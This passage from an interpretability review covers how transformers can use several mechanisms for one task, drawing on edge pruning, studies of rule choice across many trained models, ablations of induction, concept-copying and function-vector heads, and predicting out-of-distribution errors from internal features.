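The order held in four models with between 212,000 and 10.7 million parameters. Larger models made the transitions after fewer examples, but all four made them at similar levels of overall prediction error on held-out data. The second prediction started to improve when that error was slightly above 0.1, and the first when it was around 0.065.

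The model learns to match states before it learns to recall by label, although a person would probably find it easier to look up a label than to match a vector against several sequences. Daniels and colleagues point out that training minimises the average error over all positions. Matching states works at most positions in a resumed segment, so even a rough version of it lowers the average error early. Once it works, little error remains at those positions to push the model towards using the label there. The model still needs the label only at the start of a resumed segment. When recall by label eventually develops, nothing forces the established mechanism to use it.

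The explanation is plausible, but different learning curves alone don't establish different mechanisms. For the first prediction, the model has to connect the label with an earlier segment, retrieve that segment's last state, and apply the right matrix to it. For the second prediction, the relevant state is the latest input. Even if the two predictions shared most of their processing, the one that needs an extra retrieval step might well emerge later.

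### Edge pruning

The tests so far concern the information behind each prediction, not whether different parts of the network produce the predictions. To investigate this, Daniels and colleagues adapted edge pruning, a method from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues' *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

Edge pruning keeps the model's weights fixed and assigns each edge a *mask* z between 0 and 1. What the edge delivers is then

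z y + (1 − z) ỹ

where y is the sending component's output on the actual prompt and ỹ is its output on a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer. With z = 1 the edge works normally, and with z = 0 it carries only the substitute. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, adjusts all the masks together. It tries to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes it to close as many edges as possible. Rounding every mask to 0 or 1 at the end leaves a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this on two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and it recovered the correct circuit exactly in both.

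Daniels and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They set closed edges to zero instead of a substitute value, and their search minimises the squared error of the predictions instead of the difference from the full model's output. The search therefore looks for a circuit that can do the task, even if it behaves differently from the full model. They ran the search separately for the first and second predictions, on prompts with five systems. The errors in this table are means.

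| Network | Edges | Error on first prediction | Error on second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit's error on its own prediction is small, though about five times the full model's, and its error on the other prediction is far larger. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although it comes from isolating parts of the network instead of damaging them. The two circuits share no edges.

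Two random sets of 200 and 40 edges from this network would share no edges about 78% of the time, so an overlap of zero is what one would expect of unrelated circuits. Related circuits usually overlap much more than they would by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". One circuit came from prompts with an instruction and the other from prompts with worked examples. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the smaller circuit and about 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. Each circuit also worked fairly well on the other kind of prompt.

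However, some differences between circuits come from the search itself. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned GPT-2 Small 12 times on each of three tasks, changing only the random initialisation. Two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50% to 70% of their edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, likewise found that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. The overlap between two circuits for the *same* prediction would be a useful baseline for the recall model, but Daniels and colleagues report only one circuit for each prediction.

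The errors in the table are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the lack of overlap between the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends testing each circuit on the other's condition for this reason, and here both circuits do badly on that test.

### What the pruned circuits leave open

Pruning tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for a prediction. Daniels and colleagues did not run the reverse test of removing either circuit from the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a similar test in GPT-2 Small, removing each edge of a circuit both from the full model and from the circuit itself. Edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. The same check would be informative here.

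The search data were also narrow. Every prompt contained the same five matrices in the same order, and only the starting states varied. Daniels and colleagues say that further experiments should use more arrangements, and separate data for finding and evaluating the circuits. If the resumed system was also always the first one in the prompt, as in their main tests, a circuit could have identified it without using the label.

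The circuit for the second prediction gives some reason to worry about this. Its error on the first prediction is 0.32, which is poor but well below the 0.8 that the best guess without a label would average if all five systems were equally likely to return. So the 40 edges must either carry some information from the label or exploit the fixed arrangement. If they carry label information, the circuits are less separate than their lack of common edges implies. If they exploit the arrangement, the circuit may not work on other prompts.

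The pruned model also came from an earlier training run, which used matrices drawn from a non-uniform distribution, so the pruning results and the out-of-distribution tests, strictly speaking, describe different networks. The pruning procedure does not require the surviving edges to form a complete path from input to output, which makes it harder to read a circuit as a full account of the computation.

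Distinct mechanisms can also share some steps. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Depending on the number of chains and the stage of training, a network either estimated the transition probabilities from the prompt or recognised which training chain had produced it. In the most developed forms of both strategies, the first layer attends to the preceding state. The second layer attends to what followed earlier occurrences of the current state when the network is estimating, but spreads its attention over the whole sequence when the network is recognising a chain. The recall model might similarly have a common stage that estimates the matrices and separate ways of choosing between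 them.

### A check in a language model

Daniels and colleagues used OLMo-2 7B to test whether anything similar happens in ordinary language models. This model has 7 billion parameters, and its developers released copies saved throughout training. The researchers gave these copies two examples of translation between Spanish and English, followed by a sentence to translate. In the sample prompts, "X:" introduces a Spanish sentence and "Y:" its English translation. They measured how often the model got the first token of the translation right, and how often it got the second right when given the first.

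Accuracy on the second token was higher and rose gradually, while accuracy on the first rose suddenly at around 50,000 training steps. That is about 5% of the way through the main stage of training, which ended at step 928,646 according to the checkpoints listed in *How2Everything* (2026). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage covered 3.9 trillion tokens, so the model had processed roughly 210 billion by step 50,000.

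When "Spanish:" and "English:" replaced the meaningless labels, the gap between the tokens disappeared. The early copies could therefore begin a translation, but they could not infer from two examples that a translation should follow "Y:".

The result resembles the small model's training curves, but it concerns only timing. Daniels and colleagues did not look for circuits in OLMo-2, and the curves have a fairly simple alternative explanation. A model given a Spanish sentence and the first English word has a strong hint that it should translate, and its general knowledge of English narrows down the next word. The same translation process could produce both tokens but start more reliably when the first word is present.

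Another test replaced the final "Y:" with an unseen "Z:". Accuracy on the second token stayed about the same, while accuracy on the first fluctuated widely from one saved copy to the next. Daniels and colleagues think this matches the small model's behaviour, but it matches only its behaviour earlier in training. Late in training, an unseen label did harm the small model's predictions of later tokens. The difference isn't very surprising, because the small model had learned from millions of examples that a new label introduces a new sequence, and ordinary text contains no such strict rule.

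Other work on translation gives some reason to expect common components. *Translation Heads* (2026) compares searches for the attention heads that matter most for translation at different positions in the output. Searches at the first token and at later tokens found mostly the same top heads, both for identifying the target language and for translating, although the results varied more in smaller models. This is evidence against the idea that language models start and continue a translation with entirely different parts, but it does not exclude separate circuits, since two circuits can use the same head through different edges. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) looks more directly for what initiates a translation, starting with internal features that are active at the end of the source text, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. A similar search in OLMo-2 before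 and after step 50,000 could show whether a new mechanism appears around that point.

### One behaviour or two

Daniels and colleagues conjecture that transformers use several mechanisms for a single task that spans several tokens. Their recall task is a single task in that the correct output is always the next state of the labelled system, and recall by label could produce all of it. But the model has less information at the first prediction than at the second, so the task could equally be described as two behaviours, finding a sequence from its label and continuing a sequence already under way. Under that description, it is hardly surprising that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

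For the later predictions, both candidate mechanisms fit the ordinary data, and the out-of-distribution tests showed that the model relies mainly on the observed states, with some influence from unfamiliar labels. The later predictions alone are therefore a case of telling apart two mechanisms behind one behaviour, regardless of how one describes the first prediction.

It is less clear how separate the two mechanisms are. The tests show that they choose an earlier segment differently, but both then have to estimate a matrix from that segment and multiply a state by it. A network with one shared predictor and two ways of choosing the segment could produce all four test results. It could also produce the training curves if choosing by label developed late. Only the pruning results are evidence against such a network, and they come from a single arrangement of systems in a different training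 run. Patching the activations that carry the matrix estimate would test for a shared predictor more directly, by showing whether the first and second predictions change together.

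## Out-of-distribution tests across many separately trained models

Daniels and colleagues studied a handful of recall models, and other models trained on the same task might have turned out differently. A number called the *random seed* determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. To see how much models vary, researchers train many that differ only in their seeds, or in a few settings such as the number of layers. They confirm that the models do equally well on ordinary test data, then give them discriminating inputs and sort them by the rule their answers follow. With enough models, they can also look for internal features that tend to accompany each rule.

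### Counting or nesting

Li and colleagues did this with the two bracket rules. They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of *weight decay*, which pushes weights towards zero during training. For each of these 18 combinations, they used five sets of starting weights, each with three orderings of the data. All 270 models classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly.

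The test for telling the two rules apart consisted of 1,000 strings like "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts gets 0% and a model that only checks nesting gets 100%.

Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, making them pure counters, and 28 scored at least 90%, though only three rejected every string. The other 176 scored in between, so many models followed neither rule strictly, although Li and colleagues see rule-following as categorical. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer model learned to check nesting. Most two-layer models came close to the nesting rule, while the scores of three-layer models varied greatly. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often changed the score by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme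 case by over 90.

About a dozen one-layer models followed a third rule, accepting strings that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. They scored around 55% because about that share of the test strings began with a closing bracket. The score could be mistaken for a mixture of counting and nesting, but the models' answers to individual strings showed the third rule. The models cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

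Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the models suppress it on ordinary strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. The rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove weights a model no longer needs, and other one-layer models often seemed to pass through a first-bracket phase before settling on counting. If they are right, these models have one mechanism for ordinary strings and another that takes over on unfamiliar ones.

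### The influence of training data

The training data can make the choice of rule more or less predictable. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct, *hierarchical* rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler *linear* rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In the training questions, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's, so both rules gave the correct question.

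The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the structure of these statements strongly affected which rule they learned. When none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When only some did, the result depended on the seed. Runs that stabilised ended at 0% or 100% on the discriminating sentences. In other runs, that score kept rising and falling during training, although accuracy on ordinary sentences was perfect and stable. A researcher who examined one of these unstable models at a single point in training could describe a rule that the model no longer followed a few thousand steps later.

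Whether the models learned a general rule also depended on the number of sentence structures in the copied statements, all of which had a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With between five and 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the general rule.

### Predicting the rule from attention

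Li and colleagues also asked whether a model's attention on ordinary strings predicts its answers on discriminating ones. They call a bracket a *violation* if, at that point in the string, closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation. They measured each head's attention to each bracket from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other brackets. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

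Some hierarchical heads, which Li and colleagues call *violation-detecting*, always attend more to violations. The more common *sign-matching* heads attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets otherwise.

Models in which at least one head was hierarchical on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on discriminating strings. Li and colleagues compared this predictor with two classifiers, one trained on five general attention statistics and one given only the model's depth, width and weight decay. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

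| Predictor | Tested on a random selection of models | Tested on an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random selection, knowing the settings was more useful than looking inside the model. A third of the models had one layer, and since these never learned nesting and never had hierarchical heads, they were easy to classify from either the settings or the heads. The last column is a harder test because it covers only two- and three-layer models. There the settings were almost useless, while attention still carried some information. The head-based predictor's score of 0.73 means it gets about one comparison in four wrong.

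Li and colleagues examined a second population of 79 question-forming models that followed Qin and colleagues' training procedure and differed essentially only in their seeds, which removes the influence of settings. They looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and having one predicted the hierarchical rule with a score of 0.76.

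### Ablating the predictive heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head in a bracket model attend equally to all earlier tokens. This removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network intact. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

On discriminating strings, the effect depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at it, even though both types of head are about equally good predictors that a model follows the nesting rule. Ablating one head at a time or substituting each head's average attention pattern had weaker effects in the same directions. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average preference for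 the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point and left ordinary accuracy perfect.

A feature can therefore indicate which rule a model follows without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. Hair colour can help predict how a patient will respond, but dyeing someone's hair would not change the response. The sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest. Li and colleagues also consider that the heads might be useful on ordinary strings and malfunction on unusual ones. Weight decay makes these heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-bracket rule.

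The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. For the predictions, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, but the reversal appears when they classify heads by their behaviour on discriminating strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favour violations on discriminating ones. When Li and colleagues kept the ordinary-string classification, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. The heads used as predictors therefore only partly overlap with the heads that oppose the rule.

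The nesting rule rejects all of the test strings, so an ablation that only made a model more inclined to reject would also raise its score. The ablation can't have made the models reject everything, since half of the ordinary strings are valid and accuracy on those hardly changed. But it could have made them reject strings they were undecided about.

Both kinds of evidence are still needed. Someone who saw only the correlation might strengthen a model's sign-matching heads to make it check nesting, and could achieve the opposite. With only the ablations, they would dismiss the heads in the question-forming models as irrelevant and miss a useful predictor of how a model will behave. Ablation did little damage on ordinary strings, and Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms hide its effect there. The damage on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with how much ablation changed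 a model's answers on discriminating strings.

The correlational approach needs a large population of models whose rules are already known. Building one takes little compute for networks this small but a great deal for large language models. Li and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and note that individual heads may matter less in larger models.

### Two rules inside one model

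The evidence so far shows that different models can follow different rules, but not whether one model contains several mechanisms. If a group of models averages 50% on inputs where the two rules give different answers, half of the models may follow each rule, or every model may follow each rule half the time. Scoring each model individually distinguishes these cases, but even a model that scores 100% may contain the other rule in a form that does not currently affect its answers.

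Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, looked for such hidden rules by pruning. They took a question-forming transformer partway through training, when it got 30% of the discriminating sentences right. They kept its weights fixed and searched for subsets of its 48 attention heads that would behave in a particular way with the other heads' outputs set to zero. When the search rewarded correct answers on 100 discriminating sentences, it found a subnetwork that got 100% of such sentences right. When it rewarded correct answers on training data and wrong answers on discriminating sentences, it found a subnetwork that scored 0% on discriminating sentences and 100% on ordinary ones, as the linear rule would.

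The linear subnetwork first became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of training, even as the full model followed the hierarchical rule more closely.

A search over so many subsets might create the behaviour it is meant to find. Ahuja and colleagues checked this by pruning networks with random weights, and every search failed. They also trained a model on data that included 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, and could not find a linear subnetwork in it after trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. Adding examples that fitted only the linear rule had the reverse effect. The two subnetworks therefore seem to depend on ambiguous training data and not on pruning alone.

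However, the experiment doesn't show that the full model runs two separate procedures whenever it forms a question. A network might locate both auxiliaries and then compare them, and removing some heads could shift its choice towards either one. Another complication is that neither search reliably succeeded in models with one head per layer, although these models generalised better on average than those with four.

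*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) found evidence against separate subnetworks in the language model BERT. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to say yes if the sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". They then pruned half of the trained model's components, repeating the process with 12 random seeds. The search could remove attention heads or feed-forward blocks, but it removed only heads. All the resulting subnetworks were within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary data, but their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of sentence where the shortcut fails. Some subnetworks did better on swapped subjects and objects, and others did better on sentences with "if".

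The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork of BERT, including much smaller ones that relied almost entirely on shortcuts. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences. Earlier researchers had explained sudden generalisation in small models trained on algorithmic tasks as competition between several solutions. The shared heads are evidence against that explanation for BERT, because subnetworks that generalise and subnetworks that don't should then have few parts in common. During training, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on discriminating sentences also grew as the model began to generalise, whereas a switch to a more compact solution would have made it shrink.

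Bhaskar and colleagues then ablated three of these shared heads from the full model. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.4% on ordinary examples, but from 86.7% to 3.6% on examples with the subject and object swapped. The better solution apparently builds on the shortcut, since other heads use the information about shared words to detect when the shortcut fails. Deleting the shortcut would therefore make the model less reliable. A researcher who saw only the pruned subnetworks could easily have mistaken one mechanism, with more or fewer of its parts present, for several.

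The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Ahuja and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sentences that fitted two rules perfectly, and used a search that rewarded opposite behaviours. Bhaskar and colleagues used a pretrained model and optimised their subnetworks only to imitate it on ordinary data. The subnetworks for opposite rules could also share many heads, since different behaviour does not require separate parts.

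Later work suggests that even a high-scoring subnetwork may not follow the rule researchers hoped to find. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "in the room" described only direct objects. In the discriminating sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47.0% of these correctly, and a subnetwork found by pruning translated 91.4% correctly.

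Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's internal states. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they erased information about phrase boundaries, but not when they erased information about which words depend on which. They conclude from this and more selective erasures that the subnetwork relies partly on grammar and partly on a non-grammatical method that the model had learned early in training.

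### Predicting individual errors

Internal features can also help predict when a single model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made such predictions, mainly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their most successful method checks whether the model's usual mechanism is working on a given input.

In the IOI task, for instance, the model has to represent whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Huang and colleagues first use interchange interventions to find where the model stores this. They then take the stored value from a new sentence whose answer is the first name and copy it into runs on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If a familiar sentence mentions Alice and then Bob, the model should now answer "Alice". The method assigns a higher probability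 that the model's answer to the new sentence is right when such answers appear more reliably.

The tests covered five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar input, such as a different language, typing errors or rephrased instructions. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. This method scored highest in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. When the names in the IOI sentences came from another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence in its answers. When a lira sign replaced the dollar sign in a task about price ranges, it scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence.

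The advantage was smaller or absent where researchers know less about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the method scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Confidence also scored higher in one version of an instruction-following task, with 0.931 compared to the method's 0.860.

The IOI score of 0.997 suggests that the model rarely reached the right answer by a route that bypassed the stored position. If it had done so often, the method would have ranked those answers alongside the wrong ones, and the score would have been lower. The result does not rule out several routes that all produce the same stored position. GPT-2 Small, for example, has two ways of detecting the repeated name.

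Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. This may be compatible with the finding on sign-matching heads, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model follows before it receives any unusual input, whereas Huang and colleagues run one model on the unusual input and predict whether that particular answer is right. A by-product of training could distinguish one model from another without explaining why a model gets one sentence right and the next one wrong.

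More recent studies compare whole circuits instead of single features. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, find an image classifier's circuit for each category in different image styles, such as photos and sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same category in two styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different categories. Across 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations. The classifiers included four architectures and four training methods, so some of this correlation may reflect differences that these settings alone would predict, as in the bracket models.

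*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that language models generalise better between two ways of writing an arithmetic problem when both engage the same internal units. It also notes that finding shared units does not show which procedure they carry out, so the overlap can help predict whether a model will generalise but does not identify its mechanism.

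## Selective ablation of copying and in-context learning in language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model to see which rules they learn would cost too much, so researchers who suspect that a pretrained model has two mechanisms usually study a single copy. They ablate a group of attention heads for each suspected mechanism and check which tasks get worse. They have used this method to closely study how models copy earlier text and how they learn a task from examples in the prompt.

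### How induction heads copy

If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two kinds of attention head, working in sequence, can produce this guess.

1. At B, a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends to A, one position back. It adds to B's vector the information that A came just before.
2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer attends to positions whose vectors carry this information, which leads it to B.
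3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Induction heads work on any tokens, so researchers find them by running a model on a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. A head's *induction score* is the share of its attention, averaged over the copy, that goes to the token that followed the current one in the original.

The score measures where a head attends, but not how it finds that position. The online post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that people use "induction head" both for heads with this behaviour and for the mechanism above, which does not fully explain even a two-layer model. High-scoring heads can also differ from one another. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined cases in which a token had several earlier continuations, and found that induction heads in the language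 model Qwen2.5-1.5B used different strategies to choose among them.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether copying depends on previous-token heads. Ablating eight of them in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set left it at 4.40%. A separate search for induction heads found a circuit that shares none of these eight, and ablating it also brought accuracy close to zero. The two circuits are nonetheless consecutive stages of one mechanism. This is weak evidence on its own because the starting accuracy was so low, and in another model, OLMoE, ablating random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

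Copying depends on more than the most obvious heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of a model's ability to copy random tokens, and a larger group that included them accounted for nearly all of it, although the other members had almost no effect individually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, ablating the top induction head reduced a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. Identifying a copying mechanism therefore requires finding tasks that survive the ablation, as well as showing that it damages copying.

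### Copying tokens and copying words

A model could copy "waxwing" one token at a time ("w", "ax", "wing"), or it could retrieve the whole word and then spell it out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for separate attention heads for the two methods in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their test prompts contained a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then the same random sequence followed by "w", so the right continuation is "ax". In a second version, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens so there was nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the original prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and patched it into the altered prompt. A head that carried only the next token would make "w" more likely but should have little effect on "ax" one step later. If the patch made "ax" more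 likely, the head had probably carried the whole word.

The head's *concept copying score* is the average increase over 1,024 names of people and things. The *token copying score* uses random tokens instead of names and measures the probability of the next token.

Individual concept heads have tiny effects on this measure. The top one in Llama-2-7B raised the probability by only 0.0011, and the next one by about a tenth of that. Two other results still support the ranking. The best concept heads raised the probability of a name's second token at least three times as much as any head raised that of the second of two random tokens. Concept heads also tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually store the word's meaning, while token heads attended to the token they were about to copy. The two scores did not correlate positively in any model.

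Feucht and colleagues then ablated the heads with the highest scores. Each prompt contained a list of ten words and a matching second list with its last entry missing. The second list held translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In some prompts, the items to copy were meaningless strings of tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
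|---|---|---|
| Copying meaningless strings | Fails | Almost unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Almost unaffected | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected |

Feucht and colleagues interpret the last row to mean that either method is enough to copy an English word. By itself, the row would fit equally well if neither group of heads was involved in copying English words. Ablating both groups at once would distinguish these possibilities.

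Other evidence comes from what the ablated models wrote. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the top 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads in total, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and reordering the clauses. Llama-3-8B, with the same number of heads ablated, replaced a Python loop with a single line that does the same thing. The other three models also changed the code, but their versions were not equivalent to the original.

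### Whether this is a double dissociation

Llama-2-7B translates better without its token heads than without its concept heads, and the reverse holds for copying meaningless strings. This cross-over rules out a single shared resource that helps with both tasks. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, because Feucht and colleagues chose the heads by their patching scores and did not search through many ablations for striking effects.

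The other models show this pattern less clearly. Llama-3-8B mostly follows it, although it seems to use both groups of heads to change words to capitals. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also harms the copying of meaningless strings. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but suggest that the two methods may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. The doubt about the double dissociation in Pythia concerns the effect of ablating token heads, since in all four models ablating concept heads harms tasks that depend on meaning much more than surface-level ones.

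When each word is a single token, the separation in Llama-2-7B is weaker, and token heads may help with translation.

Feucht and colleagues compare the paraphrasing model to people with deep dyslexia, one of whom read "canary" as "parrot". Plaut and Shallice's network simulated this disorder. The caution about that network's cross-over also applies to Llama-2-7B. The two sets of heads contribute very unequally to the two kinds of copying, but both kinds could share the rest of the processing.

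*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that ablating a model's "repetition heads" lowered its accuracy but did not degrade a measure of how consistently later heads represented concepts across two question formats. Ablating random heads degraded that measure more. These results support some independence between repetition and concept representation, but without the reverse case they show only a single dissociation.

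### Function-vector heads

Translation also depends on a third kind of head, the *function-vector head*, or FV head. The outputs of these heads make up a *function vector*, an activation that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

Ablating either concept heads or FV heads lowers translation accuracy, so ablation alone cannot show that they do different things, but patching can. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept heads while it translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". When they patched FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German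 word into English instead of Russian. Concept heads therefore supply the meaning, and FV heads help to set the output language. The FV result is less general, since patching these heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one did not produce Italian.

### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

*Few-shot learning* is in-context learning from a handful of examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, but it used a different measure. That measure is now often called *token-loss difference*:

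token-loss difference = loss on token 50 − loss on token 500

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so a larger difference means the model's predictions improve more as the text goes on.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked heads by induction score and by FV score. To calculate a head's FV score, they averaged its output over prompts that demonstrated a task with ten examples. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts to make the examples useless, inserted the average output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

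The top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score shared no heads in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since in most models the top FV heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90% to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high FV scores.

This correlation can mislead a researcher even when the top groups don't overlap, because ablating the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores also removes many of the best FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks not used for the ranking. At first, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating random ones, and the harm approached that of ablating FV heads as they ablated more heads.

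They then ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it considerably, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two ablations had similar effects.

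These results show that large models can do without most of their pure induction heads on these tasks, but induction may still matter in heads that score high on both measures. Sparing those heads from ablation removes a source of confusion but leaves some induction in place.

Token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating FV heads did, although this gap shrank with size. Together with the few-shot results, this forms a crossed pattern. But damage that raises the loss equally at both positions leaves token-loss difference unchanged. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that ablating most other heads increased in-context learning on this measure, probably because the damage impaired ordinary prediction and left more for the context to improve. The crossed pattern therefore shows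 that the two measures capture different things, but it is less direct evidence for two mechanisms than the copying results are.

Later studies complicate the division between induction heads and FV heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two variants, one built by repeatedly duplicating layers during training and one that passes its data through the same block of layers twice. Ablating induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in both variants than in the ordinary model, though FV heads remained important. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on its design as well as its size.

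FV heads may not be a single group either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate FV heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Some heads, which Wang calls *writers*, supported the correct label, while others, called *cancellers*, opposed it. The effects below are changes in the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities (correct minus incorrect), for the 410-million-parameter model on one family of rules.

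| Heads ablated | Change in support for the right label |
|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 |
| Both | 0.00 |

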